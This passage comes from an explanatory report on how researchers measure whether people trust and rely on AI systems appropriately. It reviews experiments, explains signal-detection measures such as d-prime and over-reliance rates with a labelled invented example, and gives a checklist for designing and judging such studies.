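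Some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the information, because the informed ride always came second. Another 15 participants took two rides without any information, and their trust did not change significantly. But they switched cars between rides, and the paper gives no crash figures for them, so this comparison does not rule out an effect of practice.

#### Changed behaviour without changed trust

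Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. Their participants judged whether pictures made of small squares contained more blue or more orange. They answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over 300 pictures, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The researchers measured dependence as

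dependence = times the person switched to the aid's answer ÷ times the person's first answer differed from it.

Dependence tended to rise in the group whose aid improved and fall in the group whose aid got worse. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was (p < 0.001). Trust ratings, which participants gave every ten pictures, did not differ significantly between the groups or change over time, and neither did self-confidence. A researcher who saw only the questionnaires would have concluded that participants hadn't noticed the change in the aid.

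Participants' final accuracy also rose with the aid's reliability, but this doesn't show that they used the aid well. Someone who switched to the aid's answer in a fixed share of disagreements would also do better as the aid improved. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants could not judge their own performance and relied on the aid whether or not their first answer was right. They excluded 59 of the 139 recruits because their first answers were little better than chance, so the results describe fairly attentive people.

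### How researchers have measured calibration

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust and found three main ways of measuring success:

- Most commonly, researchers checked whether people rated a reliable system as more trustworthy than an unreliable one. People can pass this test and still overestimate both systems.
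- Some calculated the correlation between trust and the system's capability. Someone who overreacts to every change in capability can score well on this measure.
- Eighteen papers compared people's behaviour with ideal behaviour, for example by counting how many images they left to an automated aid. This comes closest to measuring decisions, although people may delegate to save effort, not because they trust the aid.

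None of the 96 papers reported a field study, so the evidence came entirely from laboratories and online experiments.

According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers also use different names for the same measure. Some treat the number of times users follow an AI's predictions as a measure of trust calibration, and others as a measure of appropriate reliance. Researchers who claim to have calibrated trust may therefore have counted how often users accepted the AI's answers, or only given them a questionnaire.

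Another approach is to subtract a score for the system's trustworthiness from a score for the user's trust, much as Ventura and colleagues measured the distance between ratings and performance. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that does this continuously and intervenes when the gap exceeds a threshold. After analysing 144 logged steps from 15 sessions, they concluded that comparing two summary numbers was itself a problem. The trustworthiness score, for instance, started from a general benchmark rather than evidence about the user's task. They recommend comparing the underlying evidence instead. Their study examined how the software behaved and did not test whether its users decided better.

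*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a newer review, covers 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, so at least five reported over-reliance but not under-reliance. In such a study, a general loss of trust can look like an improvement unless another measure shows how often people rejected correct answers.

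### Measures of reliance and a worked example

Let *H* be the share of the system's right answers that users accept, *F* the share of its wrong answers that they accept, and *q* the system's accuracy. Then:

- over-reliance rate = *F*
- under-reliance rate = 1 − *H*
- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- team accuracy = *qH* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *F*)

The measure *d′*, pronounced "d-prime", comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A user with a *d′* of 0 accepts wrong answers at the same rate as right ones. The formula for team accuracy assumes that every override turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one, which is true of yes-or-no questions. On other tasks, a user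 can replace one wrong answer with another, so researchers have to score the final decisions directly.

The theory also has a measure of response bias, −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is negative if people lean towards accepting answers and positive if they lean towards rejecting them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as having too lenient a criterion for accepting answers, given the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as having one that is too strict.

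The figures in this example are invented. An AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Users see its answers with no description of risk, after a generic warning, or after a few risk scenarios.

| | No description | Generic warning | Risk scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 60 | 75 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 50% | 40% |
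| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 25% | 6% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.79 |
| Response bias | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.64 |
| Team accuracy | 80% | 70% | 87% |

Without a description, users catch four errors and reject four right answers, so they do no better than if they had followed the system every time. The generic warning cuts over-reliance from 80% to 50%, but accuracy falls by ten points because users reject 20 right answers and catch only 10 errors. The warning would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance. Most of the fall in accuracy comes from the change in bias. If discrimination had stayed at 0.80 while users accepted half of the wrong answers, they would have accepted about 63 right ones, for an accuracy of 73%.

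The scenarios also make users more cautious than they were without a description, but mainly about wrong answers. Users reject eight more wrong answers and only one more right answer.

If users accepted a random 80% of answers to match the system's accuracy, their *d′* would be 0 and only 68% of their decisions would be right.

Team accuracy treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, which they rarely are. If accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.7 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the generic warning is better than no description, despite its lower accuracy. The scenarios are better than the warning at any ratio, because users make fewer errors of both kinds with them. Researchers should report both error rates so that readers can weigh the two errors for their own use.

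Researchers also need enough wrong answers to estimate *F*. If a participant sees only four and rejects them all, *F* is 0 and *d′* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, which makes *F* 0.5/5, or 10%. It also advises estimating discrimination across several tasks, because a single task usually contains few errors.

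### Counting only disagreements

A user who accepts an answer may have reached it independently. To separate agreement from reliance, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked people to answer first, then showed them the AI's answer and let them revise their own. Researchers can then calculate two shares from the disagreements:

- relative AI reliance: how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right;
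- relative self-reliance: how often people keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to reanalyse ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. These averages imply a *d′* of only about 0.43.

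A rough calculation also shows how much accuracy people lost by failing to tell good advice from bad. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and people who saw its advice would have been right in about 74%. If they had chosen correctly every time they disagreed with the AI, they would have been right in about 90%. Most of the loss came from rejecting good advice, so a warning that only made people more cautious about the AI would have lowered their accuracy further.

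Berger and colleagues also simulated an alternative in which no one has to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI answer separately, and a second person, who does not see the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. This was about 4.5 points more accurate than giving people the advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A hospital or firm should compare scenarios with alternatives like this as well as with giving no description.

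Holland and colleagues suspect that asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may change how they view that advice. Most people also don't use a chatbot or a self-driving car this way. Researchers can instead have a separate group work without the AI and use that group's answers to estimate how often people would have disagreed with the AI. Berger and colleagues did this for the datasets that had no first answers.

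### Designing a sound test

Users who get better at telling when to trust the system may have recognised a scenario they read about, or the description may have made them think harder about every case and so catch more errors of all kinds. A test needs suitable comparison texts and several kinds of case to tell these explanations apart.

For the system that finds notice periods in contracts, researchers could randomly assign office workers to read a neutral text about the software, a generic warning, or a scenario about amended contracts. All three texts should have the same length and reading time, unlike those in the experiment with health cards. The generic warning is included because a scenario would usually replace one.

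The workers would then handle a mixture of contracts, including some with a weakness that no text mentions, such as badly scanned pages. Compared with the neutral text, the scenario should have these effects:

| Type of contract | If workers recognise the scenario | If they only form a worse impression of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Amended (described) | More checks | More checks |
| Badly scanned (not described) | Little change | More checks |
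| Ordinary | Little change | More checks |

If workers checked scanned contracts more often but not ordinary ones, that would suggest they had applied the lesson to a related weakness. If they checked scanned contracts less often, that would suggest the scenario had falsely reassured them about everything it left out.

The researchers should also work out how well workers could discriminate in the scenario. A worker who checked every amended contract and no others would have a *d′* of only about 1.82, because some errors are in ordinary contracts and the system is right on most amended ones. A group that reached 1.5 would have learned most of what could be learned from the scenario.

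#### Stakes

Participants who lose nothing by accepting a wrong answer have little reason to check it. In a fair test, missing an error would reduce a participant's bonus by 20 times as much as checking an answer would, the same ratio the office worker faces.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) describes an experiment that suggests how much the conditions of a test can matter. Forty drivers could watch videos while a simulated car drove along a motorway. The first drive was in sunshine. The second had heavy rain and four slight swerves by the car, and the researchers told participants that half their payment depended on how they drove.

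| Average | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, out of 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

This supports testing under realistic risk, but it doesn't isolate the effect of stakes. The money raised the cost of an error, while the swerves were evidence that the car was less reliable. The high-risk drive also came second every time. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order should have worked against their result, because trust in automation usually grows with use.

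#### Order

The order of cases can affect trust ratings even if the system makes the same number of errors. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to rate their trust in a system after watching it classify 14 images. For most participants, the system wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. Trust was lowest when a severe error came last, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last.

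These differences were significant when participants played military operators but not when they played social media moderators. The most direct test of timing, which compares a severe error at the end with one at the start, is not listed among the significant differences. Freel and colleagues measured trust, not reliance.

Ebinger and colleagues found no effect of timing in a third drive, in which the car swerved badly either early or late. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one (p = 0.63). But they asked about trust shortly before and after each failure, while Freel and colleagues asked once at the end. Trust in the early-failure group also began to recover within seconds of the last swerve. A questionnaire at the end of a session may therefore partly measure how recently something went wrong.

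Researchers can reduce this problem by shuffling the cases separately for each participant and asking about trust more than once. Having every participant work both with and without the description creates another problem, because people can't unlearn a scenario. Researchers can avoid this by giving the description to one group and not to the other.

#### Delay, sample size and participants

The researchers should test everyone again some weeks later, with new contracts of the same types. The group with the neutral text has to return as well, since its members may also have improved with practice. Raees and Papangelis note that few experiments track how reliance develops over time.

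It is hardest to show that a scenario does no harm on ordinary cases. If people's acceptance rates on these cases have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, then with 20 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between groups is about 6 points either way, and a study could easily miss a harmful fall in acceptance. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way takes about 85 people in each group. A non-significant difference between small groups is therefore not evidence that reliance stayed the same.

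Participants should also resemble the system's users. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices. A junior doctor who can recognise a collapsed lung may use a scenario differently from an online volunteer. After a successful experiment, an organisation could give the scenario to a random half of its staff and compare the errors later found in each half's decisions.

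### Checking a claim that a description "calibrates trust"

A claim that fails the first two checks below is not evidence of better decisions. The other checks help a reader judge how much to believe the claim and where it applies.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers record what people did? | The claim is only about attitudes. |
| Do they report rejected right answers as well as accepted wrong ones? | People may simply have relied on the system less. |
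| Did people discriminate better between right and wrong answers? | Any gain in accuracy may come from accepting more, or fewer, answers overall. |
| Did people with the system do better than the system alone and people alone? | It may be better to leave the decision to one of them. |
| Did the comparison group read something of similar length? | The time and attention may explain the effect. |
| Did the test include ordinary cases and failures that the description left out? | The description may cause needless checks or false reassurance. |
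| Did errors and checks cost participants something, in a realistic ratio? | People may check more, or less, in real use. |
| Did the researchers randomise the order of cases and the assignment to groups? | Practice or a recent failure may explain the effect. |
| Did the benefit last for weeks? | The description may need repeating. |
| Is the interval narrow enough to rule out a harmful loss of reliance on ordinary cases? | "No significant difference" may hide one. |
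| Did the participants resemble the system's users? | Experts, or people who can't check the answers, may respond differently. |
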